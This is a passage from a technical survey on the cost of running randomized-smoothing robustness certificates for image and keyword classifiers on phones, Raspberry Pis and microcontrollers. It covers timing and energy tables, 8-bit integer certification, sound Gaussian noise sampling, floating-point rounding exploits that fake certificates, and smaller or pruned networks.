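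Heat has the opposite effect. A Pi 4 slows its processor when the chip reaches 80 °C, which can happen after several minutes of full load without good cooling. If the Pi slowed down during the 11-minute runs, a 40-pass burst on a cool board would be faster than the table shows. The shorter times could easily be wrong by a third in either direction, so a designer should measure them on the actual device.

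### Why batching helps small devices less

A single CIFAR-10 image uses only a fraction of a server graphics card's capacity, so the card can process many noisy copies in almost the same time as one. The speedup from processing copies together stops growing once the card reaches capacity. In the vision-language experiment by Seferis, Wu and colleagues, the times work out to a speedup of nearly 50 times for 50 passes and about 42 times for 1,000, so beyond the first few dozen passes the time rose roughly in proportion to the number of passes.

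Even one image can keep a Pi's four processor cores fairly busy. Lin and colleagues attribute the difficulty of batching on small devices to limited memory and computing power. For CIFAR-10 images on a Pi, computing power is probably the tighter limit. A layer that produces 64 values at each of the image's 1,024 pixel positions needs 262 KB per noisy copy when the values are stored as 32-bit numbers. A batch of 1,000 copies would need 262 MB for that layer, which fits in the 3.7 GB available on their Pi.

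Memory matters more with larger images. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for ImageNet networks, has 49 times as many pixels as a 32 by 32 image. The same layer would need about 13 MB per copy, or 1.3 GB for a batch of 100. A phone has to share its memory between apps, so it would have to use smaller batches.

### Phones

Lin and colleagues did not test a phone, but their results for two boards give a rough range. A recent phone's processor is faster than the Pi 4's, and its graphics unit or neural accelerator may approach the Jetson's speed, so one pass of SqueezeNet should take between 0.33 and 6.9 ms. The estimates below assume 1 ms per pass and a power draw of 8 watts, the figure Saha, Sandha and Srivastava (2022) give for a mobile processor in *Machine Learning for Microcontroller-Class Hardware*. The estimates also assume a 55,000-joule battery, about the capacity of the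 one in a Samsung Galaxy S24.

| Passes | Time | Energy | Share of battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.01 s | 0.09 J | 0.0002% |
| 40 | 0.04 s | 0.3 J | 0.0006% |
| 1,000 | 1 s | 8 J | 0.015% |
| 100,000 | 100 s | 800 J | 1.5% |

Any of these estimates could be wrong by a factor of three or more, but they are good enough to separate practical uses from impractical ones. A face-recognition lock that ran 1,000 passes per unlock would use about 1.5% of the battery over 100 unlocks a day, and the extra second at each unlock would probably bother the owner more than the battery use. A camera app that certified 10 frames per second with 40 passes each would draw an average of 3.2 watts for certification alone, emptying a full battery in less than five hours.

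Heat would also slow the longest runs. A phone has no fan and can usually dissipate only about 3 to 5 watts over a long run, so it cannot keep drawing 8 watts. Once the phone is hot, the number of passes it can run per second is the power it can dissipate divided by the energy per pass. At 4 watts and 8 millijoules per pass, that is 500 passes per second, so 100,000 passes would take about 200 seconds instead of 100. A one-second run would finish before the phone heated up much.

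### Microcontrollers

For microcontrollers, the best public timings come from MLPerf Tiny, a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons that measures how long a device takes to run a small network once. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* lists five tasks, including keyword spotting (recognising a few spoken words) and CIFAR-10 classification with a small ResNet. Energy measurements are optional, and 27 of the 70 results in the September 2025 round included them (MLCommons, 2025).

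None of these tests involves smoothing, but retraining the networks on noisy inputs would not change the time per pass. Multiplying a benchmark time by the number of passes therefore gives a reasonable estimate of certification time, excluding noise generation.

Inference time varies widely between chips. On a Cortex-M4, a common microcontroller processor, running at 120 MHz, Plumerai (2022) reported 173.2 ms for a CIFAR-10 image and 71.7 ms for keyword spotting, the fastest results for that processor in the 2022 MLPerf Tiny round. The STM32U3, a newer low-power chip, runs keyword spotting more than 48 times per second, or about once every 21 ms, according to STMicroelectronics' *Latest MLPerf Tiny benchmark results* (2025). Syntiant reported in an earlier round that the Core 2, a specialised neural processor, takes 1.5 ms and uses 43.8 microjoules for the same task.

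Only the Core 2 result comes with a clear energy figure. STMicroelectronics gives the STM32U3's consumption as 245 milliwatts, but this is probably a misprint, because MLCommons says devices in this benchmark typically use less than 50 milliwatts during inference. A more plausible figure would be 245 microjoules per inference, which is about 12 milliwatts at 48 inferences per second. Because that correction is a guess, the table uses 50 milliwatts for both general-purpose chips. Saha and colleagues give a range of 100 to 300 milliwatts for microcontrollers, which would multiply these two chips' energy figures by two to six. The percentages are shares of a coin cell holding about 2,400 joules.

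| Passes | Cortex-M4, CIFAR-10 image | STM32U3, keyword | Core 2, keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.9 s, 0.1 J (0.004%) | 0.23 s, 0.01 J (0.0005%) | 0.02 s, 0.0005 J (0.00002%) |
| 40 | 6.9 s, 0.35 J (0.014%) | 0.83 s, 0.04 J (0.002%) | 0.06 s, 0.002 J (0.00007%) |
| 1,000 | 2.9 min, 8.7 J (0.36%) | 21 s, 1 J (0.04%) | 1.5 s, 0.04 J (0.002%) |
| 100,000 | 4.8 h, 870 J (36%) | 35 min, 104 J (4%) | 2.5 min, 4.4 J (0.2%) |

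A single short certificate hardly affects the battery, even on the Cortex-M4, but the wait is a problem, and so is the drain if the device certifies continuously. Saha and colleagues note that a coin cell can run a Cortex-M4 for months or even years, but only if the chip sleeps most of the time. Running noisy passes without a break at 50 milliwatts would empty the cell in about 13 hours. In practice it would run out sooner, because coin cells deliver less than their rated charge under such a heavy load.

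Running a processor more slowly can save energy. Syntiant also tested the Core 2 at a lower voltage and about a third of the clock speed. Each inference took 4.4 ms instead of 1.5 ms but used 28% less energy, 31.5 microjoules. Forty passes would then take 0.18 seconds, which is still quick enough for many spoken commands.

Batching saves little time on a single-core microcontroller, because the chip has to do the arithmetic for each copy of the image in turn. This is true although a chip with 340 KB of memory could hold a few copies at once, since the benchmark's ResNet needs around 50 KB of working memory per image in 8-bit numbers.

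The keyword figures also depend on where the device adds the noise. The benchmark network takes 490 numbers that summarise the sound, rather than the raw recording. If the device adds noise to those numbers, the certified radius applies to changes in the summary, which an attacker playing a sound near the microphone controls only indirectly. To certify a radius for the recording, the device would have to add noise to about 16,000 sound samples and recompute the summary on every pass. The benchmark times do not include this extra work.

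Some newer microcontrollers contain accelerators that would change these estimates considerably. *STM32Cube.AI model performances*, published by the manufacturer STMicroelectronics, lists one of them, the STM32N6, at 600 billion operations per second, 3 trillion operations per joule and 4.2 MB of memory. The benchmark's ResNet needs about 25 million operations, so at peak speed one pass would take 0.04 ms and use about 8 microjoules. Real networks rarely reach peak speed, but even at a tenth of it, 40 passes would take only 17 ms. Running the accelerator at peak speed would require a new Gaussian number every 14 nanoseconds, so generating the noise could take longer than running the network.

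### Camera and keyword deadlines

A camera that records 30 frames per second leaves 33 ms for each frame. A keyword spotter that classifies one-second clips has at most a second to process each one, and less if the clips overlap to avoid cutting words in half. The table shows how many passes fit within these limits if the device does nothing else.

| Device and task | Time available | Passes that fit |
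|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 4, SqueezeNet | 33 ms | 4 |
| Phone, SqueezeNet (estimated) | 33 ms | 33 |
| Jetson Orin Nano, SqueezeNet | 33 ms | 100 |
| Cortex-M4, keyword | 1 s | 13 |
| STM32U3, keyword | 1 s | 48 |
| Core 2, keyword | 1 s | 666 |

At full frame rate, the Pi cannot complete even the 11 passes of the shortest vote. The phone and the Cortex-M4 could complete a vote only if nearly all the passes agreed. The STM32U3 could only just complete the 40 passes that confirm a radius of σ, while the Jetson and the Core 2 could run more than 40.

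A device that is too slow to certify every frame can certify only some of them. With 40 passes per certificate, the Pi could certify one frame in nine. It cannot build a certificate by pooling one or two votes from each of many successive frames, because each frame is a different input with its own p_A.

A device that mostly waits for something to happen can also run the network once on each input and hold a vote only when the result would trigger an action, such as opening a door. This reduces the average computation to little more than that of ordinary classification. It also narrows the protection, because an attacker can prevent the action by fooling the single run, after which no vote is held. Triggering the action falsely still requires changing both the single run and the vote.

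Chips designed for continuous listening have the most spare processing time. Syntiant (2025) reported that its NDP120, running at 50 MHz, was busy only about 2% of the time in the benchmark's streaming test, which feeds the network continuous sound. If running the network accounts for most of that 2%, the chip could process about 50 noisy copies of the stream at once. However, streaming networks save time by storing earlier results, and each noisy copy would need its own store. Forty copies would need about 40 times as much memory for those results, which could be the main obstacle.

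### Other defences on microcontrollers

Smoothing competes with defences that provide no proof but need much less computation. In *David and Goliath*, Costa and Pinto (2024) tested six such defences on small networks with 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, the kind that microcontrollers use. Two of the three networks came from MLPerf Tiny, including its CIFAR-10 ResNet. They did not test randomized smoothing.

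Four of the defences change only how the network is trained, so they add no work on the device. The best known is adversarial training, in which the developer perturbs images to fool the network and trains it to classify them correctly. The other two process each image before classification. Feature Squeezing reduces the number of colour levels and smooths the image with a filter. Costa and Pinto judged that it would run on Cortex-M chips that have hardware support for signal processing or floating-point arithmetic. Pixel Defend cleans the image with a second neural network of more than 2 million weights, which is too large for these chips.

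In Costa and Pinto's tests, the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network with Feature Squeezing correctly classified 83.0% of clean images and 70.6% of images perturbed by AutoAttack, a strong standard attack. But they computed the perturbations against the undefended network, so they did not test an attacker who knows about the filter and works around it. Anyone who has unpacked the app would know about the filter.

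They tested adversarial training more severely by computing new perturbations against the full-precision version of each retrained network. The strongest of these attacks reduced the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 18%, with perturbations averaging 0.66 in length. The two sets of results are therefore not directly comparable, and neither defence offers any guarantee against untried attacks.

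Costa and Pinto recommend the training-based defences for microcontrollers, and suggest adding Feature Squeezing where the chip supports it. Smoothing needs no second network, so it would fit in storage where Pixel Defend did not, but it is slow. Forty passes of the CIFAR-10 ResNet take about 7 seconds on a Cortex-M4, while an adversarially trained version of the same network classifies an image in 0.17 seconds.

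## Running the passes in integer arithmetic and supplying the noise

On an iPhone 11, running the base classifier in 8-bit integers instead of floating-point numbers made certification four to five times faster. At the running example's noise level and radius, it lowered certified accuracy by about 4 percentage points. Many small chips can do only integer arithmetic, so the classifier has to run in integers on them. Integer arithmetic also restricts the noise to whole steps, which the proof has to account for. Generating that noise takes little time on a general-purpose processor but can slow down a fast accelerator. Storing and reusing the noise avoids the delay, but an attacker who can read the stored noise may be able to defeat the certificate.

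### 8-bit networks and rounded noise

Quantization replaces each weight and each intermediate value with a small integer q, which stands for the real number s(q − z). The scale s sets the size of one step, and the offset z is the integer that represents zero. The chip multiplies 8-bit integers, adds the products in a 32-bit integer, and rescales and rounds the sum to 8 bits for the next layer. This saves storage, and it is faster because many processors can do several 8-bit multiplications in the time of one floating-point multiplication.

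Quantization alone does not stop adversarial perturbations. In *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks*, Lin, Lou and colleagues (2021) computed perturbations against a full-precision network and found that they also fooled its 8-bit version. A certificate for the full-precision network does not automatically cover the 8-bit version, because the two may classify the same noisy inputs differently. The simplest solution is to run the noisy passes on the 8-bit network itself.

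The standard proof assumes Gaussian noise that can take any real value. If the device rounds the noise to whole steps, the noisy copies can only fall on a grid of points, and the proof no longer applies as written. Lin, Lou and colleagues gave two reasons not to use rounded Gaussian noise. The first is that drawing it requires floating-point arithmetic. A device could avoid this by storing rounded noise in advance, but they thought the rounding error would be too hard to account for in a proof.

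Voráček and Hein later avoided the second problem for images whose pixels are whole numbers, as in an 8-bit photograph. For these images, rounding the noise before adding it gives the same result as rounding the sum. With a pixel value of 200 and noise of 3.7, both give 204. The rounding can therefore count as the first step of the base classifier, which then receives the image plus true Gaussian noise. The theorem holds for any base classifier, so the usual radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) is still valid.

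The certificate can be false if the noise steps are coarser than the pixel steps. Suppose the noise came in multiples of four. A pixel value of 200 would always produce a noisy value divisible by four, and a value of 201 never would. A base classifier could tell the two images apart by the remainders, however much noise the device added. Rounding more coarsely *after* adding the noise is safe. At σ = 0.5 the noise has a standard deviation of 127.5 pixel steps, too large for an 8-bit number, so a device can add it in 16-bit integers and then rescale the sum to the network's 8-bit input.

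### Integer randomized smoothing

Lin, Lou and colleagues used a different noise, the discrete Gaussian, which takes only whole-number values. The probability of each value k is proportional to exp(−k²/2σ²), with σ measured in steps.

Their proof follows the same route as the standard one. For a clean image x and a perturbation δ made of whole steps, they compare how likely each noisy image z is with and without the perturbation. The ratio of the two probabilities is

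exp((2(z − x)·δ − ‖δ‖²) / 2σ²).

The constants that make each distribution sum to one cancel, because shifting the grid by whole steps leaves it unchanged. The ratio depends on z only through its position along the attack direction, so the worst-case boundary is again flat and at right angles to the attack. The resulting radius is

R = (σ/2)(Φ_D⁻¹(p_A) − Φ_D⁻¹(p_B)),

where p_B is an upper bound on the runner-up's share and Φ_D is the discrete counterpart of Φ. With p_B set to 1 − p_A, this becomes σΦ_D⁻¹(p_A). The device can look up Φ_D⁻¹ in a stored table and report the squared radius, so it never needs floating-point arithmetic.

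Voráček and Hein could not verify this proof. The discrete distribution function rises in jumps, so a range of different probabilities shares the same value of Φ_D⁻¹, but the proof assumes that each probability has its own boundary. They also note that the formula can only return certain evenly spaced radii, while real perturbations can have lengths in between, such as √2 steps when two pixels change by one step each. With a standard deviation of 127.5 steps, the discrete Gaussian is so close to the continuous one that the numerical error is probably tiny. A designer who wants a complete proof can use rounded Gaussian noise with the ordinary formula instead and still work entirely in integers.

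The network also has to learn to handle both noise and rounding. If a developer trains it in full precision and quantizes it afterwards, small errors build up from layer to layer. Quantization-aware training reduces this problem by rounding the weights during each forward pass, so the network learns to work with rounded values. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which would prevent learning, so the training procedure ignores the rounding when computing gradients. Lin, Lou and colleagues combined quantization-aware training with discrete Gaussian noise on the training images.

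### Accuracy and speed on CIFAR-10 and Caltech-101

The test used a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, with 100,000 passes per image and α = 0.001. These are the certified accuracies at σ = 0.5.

| Method | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision, continuous noise | 54% | 43% | 32% | 22% |
| 8-bit, discrete noise | 52% | 39% | 29% | 22% |
| 8-bit, continuous noise then rounding | 43% | 33% | 25% | 18% |

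The loss at radius 0.5 was 4 points at this noise level, 2 points at σ = 0.25 and 5 points at σ = 1. The apparent advantage of discrete noise over rounded noise in the last row more likely comes from differences in training or in how the network scales its input than from the shape of the noise, because with steps of one pixel value the two distributions are almost identical at this noise level. The paper's formula for certified accuracy leaves abstentions out of the total, so if the team applied it as printed, these figures are somewhat higher than the standard definition would give.

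The second data set, Caltech-101, contains photographs of 101 kinds of object. The team cropped them to 224 by 224 pixels and classified them with a ResNet-50. At σ = 0.5, the 8-bit network scored 59% at radius 0.5 and 46% at radius 1.0, compared with 58% and 52% for the full-precision network. The team certified only 100 of these images, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

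On a desktop with an Intel i7 processor, certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 55.8 seconds in integer arithmetic and 194.4 seconds in floating point, a speed-up of 3.5 times. A Caltech-101 image took 29.5 seconds in integer arithmetic and 159.9 seconds in floating point, a speed-up of 5.4 times. On the iPhone 11, floating point took more than eight minutes per CIFAR-10 image. At the paper's summary speed-up of four to five times, the integer version would take roughly two minutes, or about 1 ms per pass.

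The paper gives the number of passes for Caltech-101 as 1,000 in one place and 10,000 in another. The smaller number fits the results better. At σ = 0.5, certified accuracy drops from about half at radius 1.0 to zero at 1.25, and the largest radius that 1,000 passes can certify is 1.23. The smaller number also fits the timings better, since 10,000 passes would require a desktop processor to run each pass of an 8-bit ResNet-50 in only 3 ms.

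The timings probably leave out the time needed to draw fresh noise. During training, the team's sampler took more than three minutes to produce noise for one batch of 256 CIFAR-10 images. That is about 0.7 seconds per image, over a thousand times longer than one integer pass on the i7. The team therefore drew noise for one batch, stored it, and shuffled it for later batches.

If 8-bit arithmetic made the Pi four times faster, a 1,000-pass certificate for the running example would take 1.7 seconds instead of 6.9. The speed-up may be smaller, because the Pi 4's processor lacks the 8-bit dot-product instructions of newer phone chips. Where floating point is available, reducing the number of passes is a better first step, since going from 100,000 to 1,000 loses about as much accuracy as switching to 8-bit arithmetic and saves far more time. The microcontroller times in the previous section are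 already for 8-bit networks, so they would not improve further.

### False certificates from floating-point rounding

Floating-point numbers keep a fixed number of significant digits, so they are finely spaced near zero and more widely spaced further out. On a calculator that keeps three significant digits, adding −6.43 to 6.50 gives 0.07, but no three-digit number added to 6.50 gives 0.0712. Anyone who sees a noisy value of 0.0712 therefore knows that the original was not 6.50. Computers keep more digits, but the same thing happens in the last few.

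Voráček and Hein's trick classifier uses this effect. It subtracts 210/255 from the noisy pixel value, adds it back, and returns class 1 if the result exactly equals the starting value. All 100,000 noisy copies passed this test when the true pixel value was 210/255, but only 46% passed when it was 0, so the smoothed classifier's answer changed to class 0. The two true values are only 0.82 apart, which is within the false radius of 1.26 mentioned earlier. That radius came from a loose confidence bound, and Clopper–Pearson would have given 1.9.

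The same trick works on whole images. Voráček and Hein built a classifier with a certified radius of 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, even though each image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They warn that a dishonest company could combine such a classifier with an ordinary network to fake certificates on a known test set, which they compare to the diesel emissions scandal. Anyone judging a vendor's claim should therefore test the product on images the vendor has not seen and ask how the product generates its noise.

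An ordinary network is unlikely to depend on these digits by accident. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) reported attacks that used rounding errors to break certificates. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce the result for smoothing, and suspect that the reported changes of class were only random variation in the vote. The risk is larger with 16-bit floating-point numbers, which phone accelerators often use. Their rounding errors are around 10⁻⁴, compared with 10⁻⁸ for 32-bit numbers.

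Floating-point results can also differ between machines, because the order of additions affects the rounding. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order and precision of operations and behave differently on the machine where they are deployed. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. Those verifiers analyse a network's calculations rather than use smoothing, but the result suggests caution about certifying on a server and then voting on a phone. Integer addition gives the same result in any order, as long as no sum overflows. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, recommended quantized networks for this reason.

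### A sound way to draw the noise

For pixel values from 0 to 255, Voráček and Hein's repair avoids both floating-point addition and the usual Gaussian generators, which also introduce rounding errors.

1. Before release, compute the probability that Gaussian noise rounds to each whole number, using exact arithmetic, and store the running totals as 64-bit integers.
2. For each pixel, draw a random 64-bit integer and find where it falls in the table. This gives the noise for that pixel.
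3. Add the noise to the pixel value, and clip the sum to a fixed range that is the same for every image.
4. If a random integer exactly matches a table entry, rounding in the table could have affected the result, so count that copy as a vote against the class.

The last case has a less than 4 in a million chance of happening anywhere in 100,000 noisy copies of a 224 by 224 image. With this sampler, the procedure correctly certified a radius of only 0.6 for the trick classifier. For one of the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks tested, certified accuracy at σ = 0.5 and radius 0.5 was 50.2% with either method.

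The table takes several minutes to compute, but this only has to be done once. At σ = 0.5, a table that covers noisy pixel values from −255 to 510 has about 1,000 entries and takes up 8 KB, which fits on a microcontroller.

Voráček and Hein measured these times per image on a V100 server graphics card, using 100,000 passes for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

| Noise | CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
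|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 9.8 s | 8.7 s |
| Sound, one batch of noise run on all images in turn | 9.9 s | 8.7 s |
| Sound, stored in files and reloaded for each image | 10.5 s | 12.4 s |
| Sound, drawn afresh for each image | 31.7 s | 129 s |

They argue that one set of noise can serve every image in a test set. Under the guarantee, at most a fraction α of all possible noise sets would produce a false certificate for any given image, and this remains true when other images share the set. But the failures are no longer independent, so one set could produce false certificates for many images at once. Cameras like the one in the earlier example would still average at most 86 false certificates a day each, but the failures could all occur on a few devices.

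The second row of the table is possible only on a server that has all the images at the start. A phone receives its images one at a time, so it would have to store the noise and reload it, as in the third row.

### What the noise costs

A CIFAR-10 image needs 3,072 random values per pass, and a 224 by 224 colour image needs 150,528. The next table shows the storage needed for complete sets of noise at two bytes per value.

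| Noisy copies | CIFAR-10 image | 224 by 224 image |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 246 KB | 12 MB |
| 1,000 | 6.1 MB | 301 MB |
| 100,000 | 614 MB | 30 GB |

A phone could easily store the noise for 1,000 copies of a small image. On a microcontroller with 340 KB of memory, storing the noise for just 40 copies would leave little room for anything else, so it should generate the noise for each copy as needed. If each value took 200 processor cycles, a Cortex-M4 at 120 MHz would need about 5 ms to generate the noise for a CIFAR-10 image, compared with 173 ms to run the network.

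Generating the noise also takes little energy. *Spintronic Bayesian Hardware Driven by Stochastic Magnetic Domain Wall Dynamics* (2025) estimates that a conventional 28-nanometre chip uses 119 to 229 picojoules to produce one 8-bit Gaussian value. At that rate, the noise for each pass takes about 0.4 to 0.7 microjoules for a CIFAR-10 image and 18 to 34 microjoules for a 224 by 224 image. A Pi uses about 42,000 microjoules to run SqueezeNet once, so the noise makes no practical difference. On the STM32N6 accelerator, which could run a small CIFAR-10 network for about 8 microjoules at its rated efficiency, the noise would add 5% to 9%.

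Speed is more of a problem on such accelerators. Pei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Probabilistic Memory for Trustworthy Edge Intelligence* that the best Gaussian generators produce fewer than 10 billion values per second per square millimetre of chip. The best AI hardware performs 1,000 to 10,000 times as many calculations per second in the same area. They studied Bayesian neural networks, which draw a new random value for every weight on every run. Smoothing needs far fewer random values because it adds noise only to the input. The benchmark's CIFAR-10 ResNet does about 8,000 operations for each one. On the fastest hardware, a generator that kept up with the network would therefore need between an eighth of the network's chip area and slightly more than all of it.

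Pei and colleagues propose a memory that adds noise to a stored value as the chip reads it. In simulations, it produced up to 1,100 billion values per second per square millimetre. *A 65 nm Multi-Modal Bayesian Inference Engine with 16.3 fJ/Sample Calibration-Free GRNG* (2026) describes a generator that uses small differences between transistors and needs thousands of times less energy than the conventional estimate. Both designs target Bayesian networks, which can tolerate noise that is only roughly Gaussian. Certification needs noise that is closer to Gaussian, because small errors add up over thousands of pixels. Voráček and Hein calculate that an error with a one-in-a-million chance per value would affect about 0.3% of noisy CIFAR-10 images and 14% of noisy 224 by 224 images.

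*TreeGRNG* (Crols, Paim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the usual logarithms and square roots with a series of weighted coin flips, each of which halves the range of possible values. This uses 3.7 times less energy per value than the previous best design, but a designer would have to check the output's resolution. The tested version produces 8-bit values with 32 steps per standard deviation. At σ = 0.5, each step would equal four pixel steps, which creates the divisible-by-four problem described above. A 10-bit version would have 128 steps per standard deviation, almost exactly what σ = 0.5 requires.

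Their generator also never produces values beyond four standard deviations. True Gaussian noise would include at least one such value in 18% of noisy CIFAR-10 images and in practically every noisy 224 by 224 image. At σ = 0.5, the designer can fix this by assigning the missing probability to the two end values and clipping noisy pixels to between −255 and 510. Noise beyond four standard deviations pushes any pixel past those limits, so the clipped result is the same as with the full distribution.

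### Reading noise from memory

Many edge accelerators have no general-purpose processor and consist mainly of circuits that multiply and add. The standard way to produce Gaussian noise also needs logarithms, square roots, sines and cosines. Ganesan, Karyofyllis and colleagues (2023) point out in *DINAR* that a dedicated noise generator also takes up chip area, and that in some designs the time needed to produce a value reveals its size.

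DINAR stores noise values in the device's main memory alongside the network's weights. The accelerator's memory controller normally reads addresses in order, so DINAR adds a small random number generator to pick addresses from the stored noise. Each read returns eight 16-bit values, and a second circuit shuffles them. The accelerator fetches the noise for the next step while working on the current layer, which keeps the delay to about 0.5%.

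Ganesan and colleagues simulated DINAR and a conventional noise generator on two small accelerators.

| Accelerator | DINAR: extra area, energy | Noise generator: extra area, energy |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, for training | 0.4%, 0.2% | 9.4%, 8.2% |
| 8-bit, for running trained networks | 0.26%, under 0.1% | 8.1%, 0.2% |

Storing 524,288 values takes 1 MB. The first accelerator adds noise throughout a network during training to protect private data. The second adds it only before the last layer, to defend against adversarial perturbations. For CIFAR-10, the second accelerator needs 32 random values per run, about a hundredth of what smoothing needs, so the energy overhead for smoothing would be higher.

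The tests of this defence used three image networks and two standard attacks that could change each pixel by up to 8 steps out of 255. The networks with noise resisted the attacks better than both the unprotected networks and a rival hardware defence, and lost less than 1 percentage point of accuracy on clean images. The results were unchanged with as few as 128 stored noise patterns. The tests used no vote and computed no radius, so they do not show whether DINAR could support a certificate.

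DINAR as designed could not supply the noise for certification, because the certificate requires independent noise for every pixel and DINAR's eight values from one address always appear together. The paper gives 40,320 possible orders for these values, but the shuffling circuit uses only three random bits, which can select just eight orders. Using only one value from each read would remove the dependence but require eight times as many reads. The stored values would also have to match the rounded Gaussian distribution very closely.

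### When the attacker can read or predict the noise

An attacker must not be able to learn which noise the device will add to a particular image. Knowing the table of probabilities or a pool of stored values does not help the attacker, as long as the device chooses from them with fresh, secret randomness. Storing complete noise patterns and reusing them is as dangerous as the fixed random seed discussed earlier, because an attacker who has read the patterns may find a perturbation that changes the vote even though it is smaller than the certified radius.

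The risk is greatest when an app ships with its noise patterns, because every installed copy has the same ones. An attacker can read them on one phone and use them against all the others. Patterns that each phone generates for itself are safer, but if the phone keeps reusing them, an attacker who can submit many images may still find a weakness by trial and error. A better option, which does not weaken the guarantee, is to generate noise while the phone is idle, use each pattern once, and delete it.

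A predictable generator causes the same problem as stored patterns. TreeGRNG gets its randomness from linear-feedback shift registers, simple circuits whose current contents determine all their future output. They return to fixed starting values after every reset, so an attacker who knows the design can restart the device and predict its noise. According to Dahiya and colleagues, PyTorch's default generator, Philox, is based on a cipher deliberately weakened for speed.

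Voráček and Hein recommend a cryptographically secure generator, whose output no efficient test can distinguish from true randomness. Dahiya and colleagues warn that the generators used to make encryption keys can take several thousand instructions per value. At that rate, one core of a Pi 4 would need several milliseconds to generate the noise for one CIFAR-10 image, about as long as it takes to run SqueezeNet. A stream cipher such as ChaCha20, started from a secret hardware-generated key, is much faster. Even at ten processor cycles per byte and eight bytes per value, it would need less than 0.2 ms per image.

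Statistical tests are a poor substitute for a secure design. In experiments by Dahiya and colleagues, one of their tampered generators passed a widely used test for Gaussian noise on 5,000 values. Some of the standard tests for random bits detected the tampering, but only on sequences longer than 100,000 bits. The full set of tests takes hours to run, so a device cannot run it before each certificate.

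### Noise inside analog chips

Some experimental chips have noise built in. An analog in-memory chip stores each weight as the electrical conductance of a tiny device and multiplies by passing a current through it. This saves energy because the weights never move, but the conductances are slightly wrong from the start and keep fluctuating.

*The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing* (Lammie, Büchel et al., 2024) tested whether this noise hinders attackers. Three attack methods all succeeded less often against a CIFAR-10 ResNet running on an IBM chip than on a digital accelerator or against the original floating-point network. The chip classified 84.3% of clean images correctly, about 4 percentage points less than the floating-point network. Attacks worked better when the attacker was assumed to have full access to the chip and could measure its signals while preparing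 the attack, but they still worked less well than on digital hardware.

These results do not provide a certificate, because the smoothing theorem requires noise with a known distribution on the *input*. The chip's noise affects the weights and each layer's outputs, and nobody has a formula for how far a perturbed image shifts the resulting votes. Part of the noise is also fixed when the chip stores the weights, so it stays the same from pass to pass, and the conductances drift over time. Lammie and colleagues expect the protection to shrink as manufacturers make the chips more precise.

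An analog chip could still serve as the base classifier for ordinary smoothing. The theorem allows a random base classifier, so a digital circuit could add Gaussian noise to the image and the analog chip could run the passes with little energy. The designer would have to show that the chip's result on one pass does not depend on earlier passes. Slow fluctuations in the conductances could violate that condition because they affect many consecutive passes similarly.

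## Using a smaller network and certifying it again

A smaller base classifier needs less computation for every noisy pass in the vote. On CIFAR-10, replacing a 110-layer ResNet with a 20-layer one cuts the arithmetic to about a sixth and reduces the average certified radius by only 3% to 5%. The loss is larger on ImageNet. A certificate for the large network may not hold for the small one, so the developer has to measure certified accuracy again after every change. The developer can reuse some of the earlier measurements only if the two networks almost always agree.

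### How much certified accuracy a smaller network loses

In *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer*, Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022) trained large and small ResNets with three methods that extend plain noise training. SmoothAdv adds adversarial perturbations to the noisy images, MACER directly rewards a larger certified radius, and SmoothMix trains on blends of each image with a perturbed version of it. The table gives average certified radii at σ = 0.25 for CIFAR-10 and σ = 0.5 for ImageNet.

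| Training method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | ImageNet, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothAdv | 0.531 | 0.547 | 0.684 | 0.820 |
| MACER | 0.507 | 0.531 | 0.574 | 0.653 |
| SmoothMix | 0.522 | 0.550 | 0.653 | 0.799 |

ResNet-18 requires a little under half the arithmetic of ResNet-50, but its certified radius is 12% to 18% smaller, so a network can't be shrunk as much on the harder data set.

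With plain noise training, the accuracy gap between small and large networks on CIFAR-10 may disappear. In *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023) tested a smoothed ResNet-20 and a smoothed ResNet-110 on 500 unperturbed images at σ = 0.5. The ResNet-20 classified 67.8% correctly and the ResNet-110 classified 66.2% correctly, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

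Even a small drop in p_A can increase the number of passes a device needs. In the running example, with a target radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.5, an input with p_A = 0.95 is certified 62% of the time using 100 passes. If a smaller network lowers p_A to 0.93, the input is certified only 29% of the time, and it would need about 165 passes to reach 62%. For such inputs, the smaller network saves time only if each pass takes less than about 60% as long as a pass through the larger one. With 1,000 passes, either network would almost always certify the input, so any reduction in time per pass would save time overall.

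Results for ordinary smoothing on networks designed for phones, such as SqueezeNet, ShuffleNet and MobileNet, are hard to find. The closest network that Vaishnavi and colleagues tested is RegNetX-200MF, which needs little arithmetic. Trained with SmoothMix at σ = 0.5, it certified 50.0% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5, the same as ResNet-110. It was not much faster to train, taking 369 seconds per round compared with 456 for ResNet-110. The times that Lin and colleagues measured on a Pi imply that switching from SqueezeNet to ShuffleNet would cut a 1,000-pass certificate from 6.9 seconds to 2.4. Nobody seems to have measured how much that switch would reduce certified accuracy.

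### Pruning a noise-trained network

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero. The usual method removes the smallest weights and retrains the rest. In *HYDRA*, Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020) used the training objective to choose which weights to remove. They gave each weight an importance score, ran the network with only the highest-scoring weights, and adjusted the scores to reduce the loss. For smoothing, they used a loss that is lower when the network's answers are stable under noise. They then retrained the remaining weights.

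Pruned CIFAR-10 networks were certified at σ = 0.25 with 10,000 passes and a target radius of 0.43. These results are for VGG-16, which has 15.3 million weights.

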